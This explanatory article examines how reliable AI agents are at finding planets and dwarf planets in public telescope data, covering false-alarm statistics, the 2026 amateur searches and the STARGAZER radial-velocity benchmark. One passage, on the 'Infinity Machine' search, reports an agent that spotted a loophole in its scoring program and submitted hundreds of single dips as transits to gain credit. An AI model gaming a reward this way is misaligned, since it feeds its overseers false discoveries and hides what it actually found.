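# How reliable are AI agents at finding real signals in telescope data?

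## What does it mean for an AI agent to find a signal in raw data?

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and decides its next step. During 2026, several people with no training in astronomy used such agents to search public telescope archives for planets around other stars, and the agents returned candidates. How likely those candidates are to be real planets depends on how a planet search works and how it goes wrong. Astronomers measured much of this on NASA's Kepler mission, years before a language model could run a search.

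Kepler launched in 2009 and observed a single field of sky for four years. It measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars every 29.4 minutes (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*). TESS, the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite, launched in 2018. It covers most of the sky one strip, or sector, at a time, and spends about four weeks on each. Its images can yield a million new light curves a month, according to *Machine Learning for Exoplanet Discovery* (2025).

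A light curve is the record of one star's brightness over time. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, it hides a small part of the star's disc and the light curve dips, usually for a few hours. The fraction of light blocked is roughly (planet radius / star radius)², or about 1 percent for Jupiter and the Sun and 84 parts per million (ppm) for the Earth and the Sun. Because the planet orbits the star, the dips should repeat at equal intervals and with equal depth. Astronomers have confirmed more than 6,400 planets outside the solar system by this and other methods, according to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Searching for distant planets with Astra*.

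### From the request to the report

Suppose a user types "look for planets in these light curves". The agent downloads the measurements from an archive. It then flattens each light curve to remove the drifts caused by spots on rotating stars and by telescopes warming and cooling. These drifts can be much larger than the dip from a small planet. Next, a program picks a trial period, cuts the light curve into pieces of that length, stacks them and looks for a dip anywhere in the stack. It repeats this for thousands of other periods. The agent ranks the results, plots the best few, runs checks on them and writes a report.

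Little of this requires new methods. In *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, Wright (2026) reports that Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute expects people to keep using such tools to "string together publicly available code". The Chinese news report *业余天文爱好者借AI从海量恒星数据中筛出系外行星候选，仍需专业复核* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a similar approach in one of the year's searches. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, had the coding agent Codex compare published search methods, merge them into one program and revise it repeatedly. One agent in the program scanned the light curves, and another inspected anything the first picked out.

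The ranking rests on a score. If a trial period collects N dips with depths d₁ to d_N, and the noise on a single dip is σ, a simple version of the score is

S = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / (σ√N)

For equal dips this is √N × d/σ, so a planet too small to show in one transit can still stand out after many. Astronomers quote S in "sigma", meaning multiples of the noise. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in the First Twelve Quarters of Kepler* (Tenenbaum, Jenkins and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with noise of 50 ppm. Four dips of 250 ppm together score 10 sigma, and so do four dips of 20, 30, 50 and 900 ppm. The equal dips might be a planet, but the unequal ones are a single large event plus three much smaller ones. So a high score gets a signal onto the list, but a person or program still has to examine it.

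*A sub-Earth-sized TESS planet candidate* (Tripp, 2026) gives the fullest account of the choices made in such a run. Jaden Tripp, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, asked an agent system named Hark to follow published methods for finding planets in TESS data and to test any candidate as thoroughly as it could. Tripp then gave only brief, non-technical instructions. The agent chose the stars, the methods and the variants of each analysis, and wrote the code and the text. The paper states that Tripp did not check the analyses.

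The agent started from signals that the official TESS pipeline had already flagged, not from light curves. It took the 38,746 that were missing from the lists of known planets and candidates, and cuts on summary statistics left 379. It then looked at the light curves of five, all around small red stars, and kept the strongest signal. A professional might well take the same shortcut, but most people who hear that an AI found a planet in raw data would imagine a different job.

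("Raw" is a loose word here anyway. The public light curves have already been through software that subtracts the effects of the spacecraft. Tenenbaum and colleagues note that an early version of Kepler's could distort a star's real variations, and even add variation on the timescales that matter for planets.)

Several groups publish their own light curves from the same TESS images, so the agent also chooses among versions. For the 2026 observations, Tripp's candidate had a depth of 304 ppm in one public version and 213 ppm in the agent's own extraction from the same images. The agent also chooses the window length for the filter that removes slow trends. The window must be short enough to remove the drift but long enough to avoid flattening the transit. The agent used 0.75 days for a transit lasting 1.28 hours. It also tried eleven other filter settings, and the inferred size of the planet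 hardly changed.

The rule for discarding outliers mattered more. The agent's adopted rule discarded only suspiciously bright points, and under it one standard search algorithm ranked the candidate third, behind two artefacts caused by single bad readings. When the agent also discarded suspiciously faint points, the same algorithm ranked the candidate first by a wide margin. This second rule is reasonable, since it removes only points far deeper than the transit, and a different standard algorithm ranked the candidate first even under the adopted rule. But the agent picked the second rule after looking at the data, and a user who read only a closing summary with a period, a depth and a convincing plot would not know that there had been a choice of rule.

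### Candidate, validated, confirmed

Astronomers grade signals by how many checks they have passed. A repeating dip that scores above the search threshold and passes the pipeline's first automatic tests is a threshold crossing event. If it looks like a transit and deserves closer study, it becomes an object of interest, and if it then passes a set of tests, it becomes a planet candidate. According to Thompson and colleagues, the last full search of Kepler's original data began with 32,534 threshold crossing events. Of these, 8,054 became objects of interest and 4,034, or about one in eight of the original events, became candidates.

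A candidate has not yet been shown to be a planet. It is validated when a statistical analysis shows that the other explanations are very improbable, and confirmed when independent evidence, such as a measured mass, establishes that it is a planet. Usage varies, and Thompson and colleagues write "confirmed" for what many others would call validated. Candidates can far outnumber validated planets. The full title of *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026) lists over 2,000 vetted candidates and over 100 newly validated planets.

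Tripp's signal is a good planet candidate, but it has not been validated or confirmed. The star has a companion so close on the sky that both fall within about one TESS pixel. The agent ran TRICERATOPS, a standard program that compares possible explanations for a dip, and got a false-positive probability of 0.26. Validation requires less than 0.015. Most of the 0.26 came from the possibility that the planet orbits the companion. Confirming the planet by measuring its mass looks even harder. The planet would pull its star back and forth at about 0.27 metres per second, and even a marginal measurement of that motion would take 100 or more observations with one of the world's best spectrographs.

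An apparent planet signal can be false in two ways. In a false alarm, the dips come from noise or from an artefact of the instrument, the processing or the agent's code, rather than from anything in the sky. In an astrophysical false positive, the dimming is real but has a cause other than a planet, most often two stars that eclipse each other. *Science Merit Function for the KEPLER Mission* (2020) keeps these terms apart, but the label "FP" in Thompson and colleagues' catalogue covers both, so anyone reusing a published "false positive rate" needs to check how it was defined.

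A higher threshold or another year of data removes most false alarms, but it doesn't remove an eclipsing binary, which will keep dimming on schedule. Conversely, a program that compares astrophysical explanations can't rule out a false alarm from the instrument. TRICERATOPS gave a combined probability of 0.995 to the explanations of Tripp's signal that involve a planet around one star or another, but the program includes only scenarios in which the signal comes from the sky, and none in which the instrument made the dips.

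### How many false alarms chance alone produces

The expected number of false alarms in a search is

stars × independent trials per star × chance per trial

A trial tests the data for a signal with one period, one starting time and one duration. Neighbouring periods give almost the same result, so there are fewer independent trials than search steps, and their number can only be estimated. Assuming 10,000 independent trials per star, a search of 126,000 stars, the size of the amateur search that Wright covered, involves 1.26 billion.

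If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), a single trial reaches 5 sigma with a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Across all the trials in this search, a 5 sigma threshold would give about 360 false alarms, although it would be strict enough in most fields. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Mission Data* (2015) gives the probability at 7.1 sigma as 6.28 × 10⁻¹³, which lowers the expected number of false alarms to less than 0.001.

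The assumed 10,000 matters a lot at the lower threshold. *Kepler Data Validation I* (2018) cites an estimate of about 10¹² tests for Kepler's whole four-year search, or roughly 5 million per star, because a longer record separates many more periods from one another. The same 126,000 stars then look like this:

| Threshold | Chance per trial | False alarms, 10,000 trials per star | False alarms, 5 million trials per star |
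|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sigma | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 360 | about 180,000 |
| 6 sigma | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 | about 620 |
| 7.1 sigma | 6.28 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0008 | 0.4 |

Kepler's designers used this kind of arithmetic to set its detection threshold at 7.1 sigma, aiming for about one statistical false alarm in the entire mission. A higher threshold would have missed more small planets. Before launch, they expected the 7.1-sigma threshold to catch an Earth-sized planet with four transits of a fairly bright Sun-like star about 80 percent of the time.

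When Tenenbaum and colleagues searched the first three years of real data, 115,645 of 192,313 stars produced a signal above 7.1 sigma. Some of those signals came from planets and eclipsing binaries, but far fewer than three in five stars are thought to have a detectable one. Further tests, mainly for dips of unequal depth or the wrong shape, cut the number to about 11,000.

Real noise causes more false alarms than Gaussian noise for several reasons. First, it is correlated. When a star or detector drifts, neighbouring readings go low together, and averaging them does not shrink the scatter as fast as the formula assumes, so the program underestimates σ and every score comes out too high. If this inflates scores by 30 percent, an apparent 7.1 sigma is really about 5.5, and the expected number of false alarms in the search of 126,000 stars rises from 0.0008 to about 30. Second, large glitches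 occur far more often than the bell curve predicts, and one big glitch can combine with small ripples at a huge number of trial periods, as in the example with the 900 ppm dip. Third, some artefacts repeat on a schedule. Kepler's signals, for example, cluster around a period of 372 days, the time the spacecraft took to orbit the Sun.

*Kepler Data Validation I* works out two examples from measured noise. The threshold would have to rise to 7.3 sigma in one and 7.6 in the other to give the protection that 7.1 was meant to give. These small corrections apply to those two light curves, not to the bad ones. *Singles in Disguise* (2026) reports that false alarms remain common from 7.1 to 10 sigma across the whole mission.

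### How many of the reports are real

Two numbers describe how well a search works. The recovery rate is the share of real (or deliberately planted) signals that it finds, and purity is the share of its reports that are real. Neither means much without the other, because a search can achieve perfect recovery by reporting every star, or perfect purity by reporting only the most obvious planet.

Thompson and colleagues measured close equivalents of both for the final Kepler catalogue. For periods under 100 days, their automatic vetting program kept more than 85 percent of simulated transits, and more than 98 percent of the resulting candidates were something other than noise. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, it kept 76.7 percent of simulated transits, and only 50.5 percent of the candidates were something other than noise. These figures make the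 search look somewhat better than it was, because they count only simulated transits that the earlier detection step had already found, and the purity figures leave out astrophysical false positives. The results also came from a large professional team that had studied the data for years.

Purity depends heavily on how rare the thing is. Write p for the share of stars with a detectable planet, r for the recovery rate and f for the share of the other stars that the search wrongly flags. Then

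purity = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

In a hypothetical survey of 126,000 stars, 1 star in 1,000 has a detectable planet. The search finds 80 percent of these planets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other stars. These three rates are made up but plausible. The search therefore finds about 101 of the 126 planets and wrongly flags about 1,259 of the other 125,874 stars. It classifies about 99 percent of the stars correctly, but only about 7 percent of its 1,360 candidates are real.

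Even if the search found every planet, purity would rise only to 9 percent. For half the list to be real, the rate of false flags would have to drop from 1 star in 100 to about 1 in 1,250. Even getting to 1 in 100 takes some competent vetting. Kepler's pipeline applied automatic tests on top of the 7.1-sigma threshold and still let through far more. *Scaling K2. II. Assembly of a Fully Automated C5 Planet Candidate Catalog* (2020) puts the count at about 16 signals for every 100 light curves.

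If planets were more common, with 1 star in 50 having a detectable one, the same search would be 62 percent pure. That is about the rate at which Kepler found candidates, roughly 4,000 among 200,000 stars. But this rate applies to the first search of the data. An amateur searching a public archive for a new planet usually comes after professional pipelines have found the strong signals. The remaining planets are fewer and fainter, while all the glitches and eclipsing binaries are still there.

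### When the agent also chooses the question

Kepler's pipeline ran the same procedure on every star, so its team could estimate the number of tests. An agent given an open-ended request has no fixed procedure. It chooses which stars to search and which kinds of signal to look for. If one method finds nothing, it can try another, and it stops when something looks good enough to report. Each of these choices is another chance for noise to produce a hit, and the formula leaves them out unless someone adds them.

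Trying many analysis methods does little to weaken the case for a very strong signal, at least when the noise is well behaved, but it does undermine weak signals and follow-up tests with moderate odds. Tripp's paper contains at least eleven trend filters, two outlier rules and two search algorithms, which could make 44 combinations. If each combination were an independent sample of noise, the 360 false alarms at 5 sigma would become nearly 16,000, while the 0.0008 at 7.1 sigma would become 0.035. The combinations aren't independent, because they all use the same observations.

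Tripp's most important test is of that kind, since it uses the observations from 2026, which played no part in selecting the candidate. The dips appeared at the predicted times, and the agent's own brightness measurements give a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ that noise would produce this match. That probability has to be corrected for the number of signals that could have matched by chance. It rises to 7 × 10⁻⁴ if we count the five signals whose light curves the agent examined, and to 0.05 if we count all 379 that survived the cuts. (The public light curves give a stronger result, below 0.012 even for all 379.) The paper uses five, which seems reasonable if the agent really did stop at five, but the person who asked for the search could not have known whether it did.

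What counts as a find can also change during a search. In *Infinity Machine*, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026) had agents search TESS data for uncatalogued transits while a separate program scored their claims. One version of that program put no limit on credit for dips that occurred only once or twice. An agent noted the loophole in its notebook and submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs as transits. The rules got stricter over several rounds, and the search ended with one unconfirmed candidate at about 3 sigma. Gaussian noise reaches 3 sigma about once in 740 independent tries, so the strength of the evidence for that candidate depends on how many other claims could have gone through the same test, including those the agents tried but never submitted.

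## What have amateurs using AI agents found, and how much has held up?

Four amateur searches became public in October and November 2026. Three were for planets around other stars, and nobody has yet validated or confirmed any of their new candidates. The fourth found what looks like a large body far beyond Neptune, and an astronomer at the observatory that took the discovery images thinks it is probably real.

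| Who searched | Data | AI tools | Reported | Outside check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel Rabtsevich, product manager | TESS, over 126,000 stars | Jev, Claude Code, Codex | One main signal and one weaker one | New TESS observations, October 31 to November 26 | No public result |
| Kevin Bond, OpenAI engineer | Kepler, about 100,000 stars | Codex | Over 200 signals, 10 of them known planets | A SETI Institute astronomer re-found two signals | Two highlighted candidates |
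| Ethan Byrd, start-up founder | Mostly TESS, about 19 million stars | Astra | 49 candidates | One candidate sent to TESS researchers | 49 candidates, paper promised |
| Joshua Wolk, Luke Farritor and Will DePue | Rubin Observatory images and older archives | Claude and other models | One distant object | A Rubin astronomer inspected the images | Probably real, not officially recognised |

### A planet prediction with a date on it

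Rabtsevich, who is 28 and lives in Spain, had no telescope and no training in astronomy. According to Wright, he gave about two months of recent TESS data to the three AI tools and pushed them "round after round" to improve their methods, checking each model's answers against the others'. He chose the tests himself and decided which results to keep. The search took about two weeks.

It settled on TIC 4206066, a star slightly smaller than the Sun and about 116 light-years away, which dims every 3.18 days. If a planet causes the dips, it would be about 1.4 times as wide as the Earth. It would block about 165 ppm of the light from a star the size of the Sun, and somewhat more from a smaller star. The star also seems to dim every 11.13 days, but Rabtsevich finds that pattern less convincing.

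The 3.18-day dips also appear in TESS data from 2018 and 2020, which is useful evidence because he picked the star from the newer observations. He then ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove the planet. In the one Wright describes, the agent received two of the three data sets and had to predict when the star would dim in the third. It predicted the dips correctly for all three combinations.

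These three successes are closer to one. Two numbers, a period and a starting time, define a regular series of transits, so three sets of observations provide only one independent check. If the first two predict the third, the other combinations will nearly always work too. If a dip lasts two and a half hours and a prediction counts as correct when it is off by no more than that, a random guess would succeed about one time in 15. The same agent ran the other 73 tests on the same light curves, so they don't count as 73 more pieces of evidence, and Wright's article doesn't give their results.

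The November observations make a much better test. Rabtsevich sent his report to MIT, whose astronomers operate TESS, and successfully asked for the telescope to observe the star the next time it covered that part of the sky. In early October he published the times when the star should dim, with about eight dips expected during the observing window. He also promised to report publicly if the prediction failed.

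No outcome appears to be public yet. That may mean very little, since TESS data usually take some weeks to reach the archive.

If the dips arrived on time, noise would be an unlikely explanation, but the timing wouldn't rule out an eclipsing binary or show which star is dimming. Tripp's candidate passed its timing test in 2026, yet about 40 percent of the missing light in the new data came from the position of the companion star, a 2 to 3 sigma mismatch that the paper doesn't explain. TIC 4206066 should be easier to follow up, because a rocky planet of the reported size would have about three times the Earth's mass and pull its star back and forth at a little over 1 metre per second, several times the speed expected in Tripp's system.

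### Bond's two signals and Byrd's 49

OpenAI describes Bond as an amateur astronomer in its post about his search, but he is also an engineer at the company, which made the tool he used. His program flagged more than 200 signals in Kepler data, including 10 from planets that astronomers had already confirmed. Faisal (2026), in *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra*, treats those 10 as evidence that the program was picking out the right kind of signal.

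Two of the other signals stood out. KIC 5689121, a cool star about half the size of the Sun, dims every 13.8 days, and a planet causing this would be about 2.4 times as wide as Earth. KIC 6691030 is fainter and dims every 4.8 days, which would fit a planet smaller than Neptune.

The reported sizes for KIC 5689121 imply a dip of about 0.2 percent, 23 times what the Earth causes when it passes in front of the Sun. Kepler's four years on one field could contain about 100 such dips, which would be a strong signal even for a faint star. Comments by Vishal Gajjar, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, may explain why nobody had listed it. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, he said that citizen scientists with AI could help explore a supplementary Kepler catalogue, a large group of stars outside the telescope's original targets. If Bond's two stars belong to that group, Kepler's official pipeline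 may never have searched them. In that case, their absence from Kepler's list of objects of interest would not help us judge whether the signals are good.

Gajjar also ran an independent search after receiving Bond's results and found the same two signals, which makes a bug in Bond's code an unlikely explanation. But the match doesn't establish that either signal is a planet, because both searches used data from the same telescope. An instrument glitch, or an eclipsing binary close to the target star on the sky, would appear in both.

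Byrd, founder of the email infrastructure company Primitive, worked on a much larger scale. After trying several models, he chose OpenAI's Astra, which reviewed published search methods, wrote the software and ran the first checks. He announced the 49 candidates on X on October 24, a month before OpenAI's post.

The search flagged 49 candidates among 19 million stars, but a program that wrongly flagged only one star in 390,000 would produce that many even if none were planets. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the detection threshold. With 10,000 independent trials per star, as assumed earlier, Gaussian noise alone would give about 190 false alarms at 6 sigma and about 0.1 at 7.1 sigma. Byrd has promised to publish a paper and the data, which would let other people rerun the search and see what the checks removed.

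At the time of OpenAI's post, one of the 49 had gone to researchers on the TESS mission and two more were waiting to go. On November 27, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) still described all of Bond's and Byrd's new candidates as unconfirmed. Many other candidates are also waiting for confirmation. NASA reports that ExoMiner++, its AI software for sorting TESS signals, picked out 7,000 candidates on an initial run. By Faisal's figures, astronomers have confirmed 1,027 planets from the whole TESS mission. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that astronomers compete for limited telescope time, and that some of the stars are too faint for follow-up with any current telescope.

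### A distant object that went missing for a week

Wolk and Farritor are software engineers, and DePue is an AI researcher. According to *Amateurs Used Claude to Find a Possible Dwarf Planet* (Faisal, 2026), they used Claude and other commercial models to write code that looks for slow-moving objects. They ran the code on early images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile, taken in April and May 2025. The images show a crowded strip of the Milky Way, where a faint moving dot is easy to lose among the stars.

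The code found an object, but for a week the team could not find it in any older survey. Earlier telescopes should have recorded something that large, and Wolk (2026) calls its absence "very suspicious" in *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate*.

Finding the dwarf planet candidate in old images required calculating where it had been. A few weeks of observations give a distant object's position and speed across the sky fairly well, but they reveal much less about its distance or whether it is approaching, so many different orbits fit. When a program runs these orbits backwards, their predicted positions drift apart, as GeekRadar's *Thirteen archive images helped trace a dwarf planet candidate* (2026) explains. An image from years earlier can rule out nearly all of these orbits, provided that the telescope was pointing at the right spot and could detect something so faint.

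Then Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released during the analysis, found a bug in the orbit code. Presumably the bug had made the team search the wrong patches of sky. Faisal attributes it to the humans, but according to the same article, the team used AI models to write search code, so another model may well have introduced the bug.

The team had looked for an error because the result was disappointing. If a bug had created a match instead, they would have had much less reason to look. Matthew Holman, a professional astronomer who found a different dwarf planet candidate in Rubin data that October, first checked "whether I or the code had done something wrong", even though his result was very welcome. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Scientists may have found new dwarf planet* that astronomers then found Holman's object, 2026 ED138, in more than 20 other Rubin observations.

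With the bug fixed, Wolk's team tested 49.5 billion orbits against old public images and, by Wolk's account, got one hit. The object appears in 13 images from 2013, 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019, taken with the Dark Energy Camera and the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. Together with the 2025 images, these give a 12-year track, and a single orbit fits every position to within 0.08 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The object takes 410 years to orbit the Sun, at between 32 and 79 times the Earth's distance from it.

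### Could one of 49.5 billion orbits fit by chance?

With so many possible orbits, some will pass close to stray dots in old images. These dots might be noise, faint stars or passing asteroids. The number of orbits that match by luck depends mainly on how many separate dates have to match.

Suppose an image contains one stray dot for every 100 square arcseconds of sky, and the code accepts any dot within 1 arcsecond of the predicted position. The chance of a false match in that image is then about π/100, or 3 percent. For k separate dates, the expected number of orbits that match by luck is

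49.5 billion × (π/100)ᵏ

Both densities of stray dots in this table are made up. The first is meant to be pessimistic.

| Separate dates matched | One stray dot per 100 square arcseconds | One per 1,000 square arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 49 million | about 490,000 |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | about 1,500 |
| 6 | about 48 | 0.00005 |
| 13 | about 0.000000001 | effectively none |

So a match on two or three dates would have been worthless. Thirteen would be conclusive, but images from the same night can share the same stray dot, and Wolk doesn't list the individual dates, so the safe count is six, one for each year. Six is plenty in fairly clean images, but in the messier ones, 48 orbits would match by luck. Many of the orbits are nearly identical, so lucky matches would come in clumps, and the 48 might be only a few false objects. The team got one hit, which is mildly reassuring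 because a search in which luck played a large part would probably have returned several.

The close fit makes a false match much less likely. Six numbers define an orbit, and each image supplies two coordinates, so six dates supply 12. Even if adjusting the orbit can make six of those coordinates fit perfectly, the other six would have to fit by chance. For stray dots scattered up to 1 arcsecond from the prediction, each coordinate has about an 8 percent chance of falling within 0.08 arcseconds, so all six would do so about once in 4 million tries. Multiplying by the 48 lucky orbits gives roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of a false match that fits this well. This calculation doesn't include the 2025 positions or the other seven archival images.

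A chance match therefore looks very unlikely if the team reported everything the images showed, but Wolk's post gives too little detail to check that. It does not identify which images the team used to fit the orbit and which ones the orbit then predicted. Dots chosen because they lie near an orbit will always fit it fairly well. The post also omits the number of old images that should have shown the object but didn't. Thirteen detections out of 14 opportunities would be much stronger evidence than 13 out of 60. The team could also have repeated the search from a made-up starting position to count how many matches occur by luck, but the post mentions no such trial.

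Mario Jurić, an outside expert who leads Rubin's Solar System Operations Team, inspected the images and ran them through the observatory's verification systems. Wolk thanks him for "verifying the find", but according to Faisal, citing *Scientific American*, Jurić concluded only that the object is probably real. The team has reported it to the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official records of such bodies. At the end of November it still had no name, and the International Astronomical Union had not recognised it as a dwarf planet.

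Its size is much less certain than its orbit. The images show only a point of light, and a small bright object can reflect as much sunlight as a large dark one. The headline figure of 590 kilometres is based on an assumed reflectivity of 12 percent. Wolk gives a likely range of 462 to 707 kilometres and allows for more than 1,000 if the surface reflects only about 4 percent. The claim that it is roughly the 50th largest known object in the solar system also depends on the assumed reflectivity.

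Holman welcomed the search but cautioned that Claude had probably drawn on open-source tools that Holman himself had built. If so, the model may deserve less credit for the discovery, though this doesn't affect whether the object exists. An agent also might not do as well at a task for which no expert had already published tools.

Professionals sometimes require more than evidence that an object is probably real before they call it a discovery. Han, Audenaert and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven Trans-Neptunian Objects and Eight Candidates Discovered by TESS*, searched eight years of TESS images by adding up the light along curved trial paths. They linked detections from different sectors into 19 new objects. They count 11 as discoveries because older images from ground-based telescopes independently show them. The other eight remain candidates, although each seems to appear in two or three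 TESS sectors. Wolk's object would probably count as a discovery by that rule if the 13 archival detections are real.

A later find has even better support. In November, Nolan Koblischke, a PhD student at the University of Toronto, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to look for Planet Nine, a hypothetical large planet far beyond Neptune. Claude didn't find Planet Nine, but in just under five hours it found a dwarf planet candidate in TESS images from 2019, 2022 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Claude helped find dwarf planet candidate, Anthropic says* (2026). Koblischke estimates that the object is 700 to 900 kilometres across. Anthropic's *A new dwarf planet, hidden in public data* (2026) reports that a team at MIT found the same object in parallel, which is stronger support than a second search by someone who already knew the first result. Koblischke is not an amateur, although he studies galaxies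 and had only recently started looking for dwarf planets. He says that someone outside astronomy could have written the prompt, which may be true, but that person might have had more trouble judging the answer.

### The searches nobody published

Rabtsevich told Wright that after he posted his result, he saw "a lot of people" begin searching TESS data for planets. Most of them have presumably found nothing, or found a candidate that was soon ruled out, and few people report such results. Suppose 500 people each ran one search, and each search had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a false candidate good enough to post. Readers would see about ten announcements and none of the other 490 searches, even if the data contained no planets.

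Companies also select which results to publicize. OpenAI published its account of Bond and Byrd on November 24, and Anthropic published its account of Koblischke two weeks later. Both companies sell the models involved and could choose among an unknown number of users' projects. Koblischke's failure to find Planet Nine is public mainly because the same search turned up something else. Even that failure is hard to interpret, since the planet may not be in the images or the agent may have missed it.

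News coverage then tends to describe the candidates that get through as planets. On October 14, more than two weeks before TESS began its new observations of Rabtsevich's star, Carballeda (2026) announced in the headline of *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA* that an independent researcher had just discovered a new planet. Even Wright's much more careful article describes the 7,000 ExoMiner++ candidates as exoplanets. Rabtsevich's published transit times partly guard against this, because anyone can compare them with the data.

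We can't calculate purity, the share of reported signals that are real, from these cases because that requires a verdict on every reported signal. Bond's search leaves about 190 signals that are neither known planets nor the two highlighted candidates, and Byrd's 49 are all unresolved. Rabtsevich hasn't published the length of the list he narrowed down, and Wolk's post doesn't include the number of moving dots the team rejected.

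Bond's program found 10 known planets, but calculating its recovery rate also requires the number of known planets it could have found. Faisal puts Kepler's total at 2,787 known planets. If Bond's 100,000 stars were a random half of Kepler's main targets, they would have about 1,400 known planets, and the program would have found fewer than 1 percent of them. If the stars came from the supplementary catalogue, there may have been barely more than 10 known planets to find, and the program could have found nearly all of them.

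## How often do agents recover a signal that is known to be there?

Recovery rates are easier to measure in tests where the researchers already know the answer. They either simulate the data or use data that experts have analysed, hiding the published answer from the agent. Most of these tests use business records, medical tables or laboratory videos. The one closest to a planet search uses the speeds of stars instead of their brightness.

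### Planets in a star's wobble

A planet pulls its star around in a small orbit, so the star moves slightly towards and away from us once per orbit. Astronomers measure this motion from shifts in the star's spectrum. In *STARGAZER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 120 sets of these measurements and asked them to infer the planets from each set.

The researchers simulated 100 of the sets, with one to four planets each, and took the other 20 from published observations of real stars. They rated 20 of the simulated tasks Easy, 40 Medium and 40 Hard. More planets, weaker signals, fewer measurements and noise from the star all make a task harder. Each agent received the times, the speeds, their uncertainties and the star's mass. It could write and run Python code, and submitted a list of planets with their orbits.

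In one Medium task, the simulated star had planets with periods of 31.2 and 117.6 days. The 75 measurements covered 107 days, less than one orbit of the outer planet. GPT-5.2 began with a periodogram, which shows how well a wave of each trial period fits the data. The highest peak was at 105 days, but fitting a simple wave with about that period left a scatter of 10.7 metres per second, ten times the measurement noise.

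The agent then fitted an orbit that could be elliptical, and the fitted period rose to 300 days, the longest the search allowed, which usually suggests a problem with the fit. The agent subtracted the fit instead of submitting it, and ran a periodogram on what was left, which showed a strong peak at 31 days. Fitting both planets together gave periods of 116.6 and 31.1 days and cut the scatter to 1.13 metres per second, close to the noise. The agent submitted this answer and passed.

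Choosing the number of planets is the delicate part, because an extra planet can always improve the fit a little. A standard way to penalise this is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

Here L is the probability of the data under the model, k is the number of adjustable quantities and N is the number of measurements. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. Each planet adds five quantities, so with 75 measurements, adding a planet lowers the BIC only if it reduces the first term by more than 5 × ln 75, or about 22. The second planet in this example reduces it by roughly 5,600. A weak planet in a short, noisy record may reduce it by less than 22.

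A task counted as solved if the submission met four conditions. Its model had to leave scatter of at most 1.5 times the typical measurement uncertainty and have a lower BIC than a flat line. It also had to include the right number of planets, with orbits that closely matched the true ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs for the language models.

| Program or model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Real stars |
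|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fitting program | 95 | 35 | 5 | not reported |
| Nested sampling (a statistical method) | 95 | 32.5 | 0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7 | 33.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 30 | 5.8 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 40 | 24.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.7 | 25 | 1.6 | 0 |
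| Kimi K2.5 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two programs at the top contain no language model. They beat every agent on the Easy tasks, and no agent beat them on Medium. The programs report only about 1.1 planets per task on average, so most of their Medium successes probably involve stars with a single planet.

Because of the time limits, these scores understate what an agent can do with more time. Easy runs were limited to ten minutes and Hard runs to 25, whereas Rabtsevich's search took two weeks. The amount of text was also capped, and many runs ended without an answer. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.2 submitted an answer in only 29 of its 60 Easy runs, and that 25 of those 29 answers had the right orbits.

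But the agents also got feedback that an amateur wouldn't get if their agent settled on the wrong number of planets. After each submission, the agent learned which of the four conditions it had failed. It could make up to 3 submissions per Easy task and 10 per Hard task, and only the best one counted.

### A good fit with the wrong planets

On the Hard tasks, the agents' models usually fitted the data well but had the wrong planets. About 97 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's submissions met each of the two conditions on fit, but only 10 percent had the right number of planets and 3 percent had the right orbits. About 60 percent of GPT-5.2's submissions had the right number of planets, but only 12 percent had the right orbits.

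The BIC condition is easy to meet, since a flat line fits poorly whenever the star really moves. The limit on scatter is much stricter, but wrong systems still met it most of the time. So a small leftover scatter, or a plotted curve that passes close to the points, is weak evidence that the agent has found the right planets.

GPT-5-mini produced a fit like that for a simulated star with three planets, whose periods were 76, 112 and 167 days. Its model had only two planets, with periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days, and left a scatter of 1.08 metres per second, compared with noise of 0.93. GPT-5-mini used all ten submissions without trying a third planet, although the test repeatedly marked the number of planets as wrong.

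Liu and colleagues describe both periods as aliases, meaning false periods that the timing of measurements or a mixture of signals can create. That seems doubtful, because both are within 2 percent of true periods. More likely, the agent found two of the three planets and distorted their fitted orbits to account for the third planet's signal. Its answer was correct about whether the star has planets, but not about which planets it has.

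Better instructions helped some models a lot. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the eight, solve Easy tasks, and they turned its successful runs into five short guides. With these guides, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72 to 100 percent on Easy, from 35 to 57 on Medium and from 5 to 17 on Hard. GPT-5.3-codex reached 26 percent on Hard. Two weaker models improved on Easy tasks but hardly at all on Medium or Hard ones.

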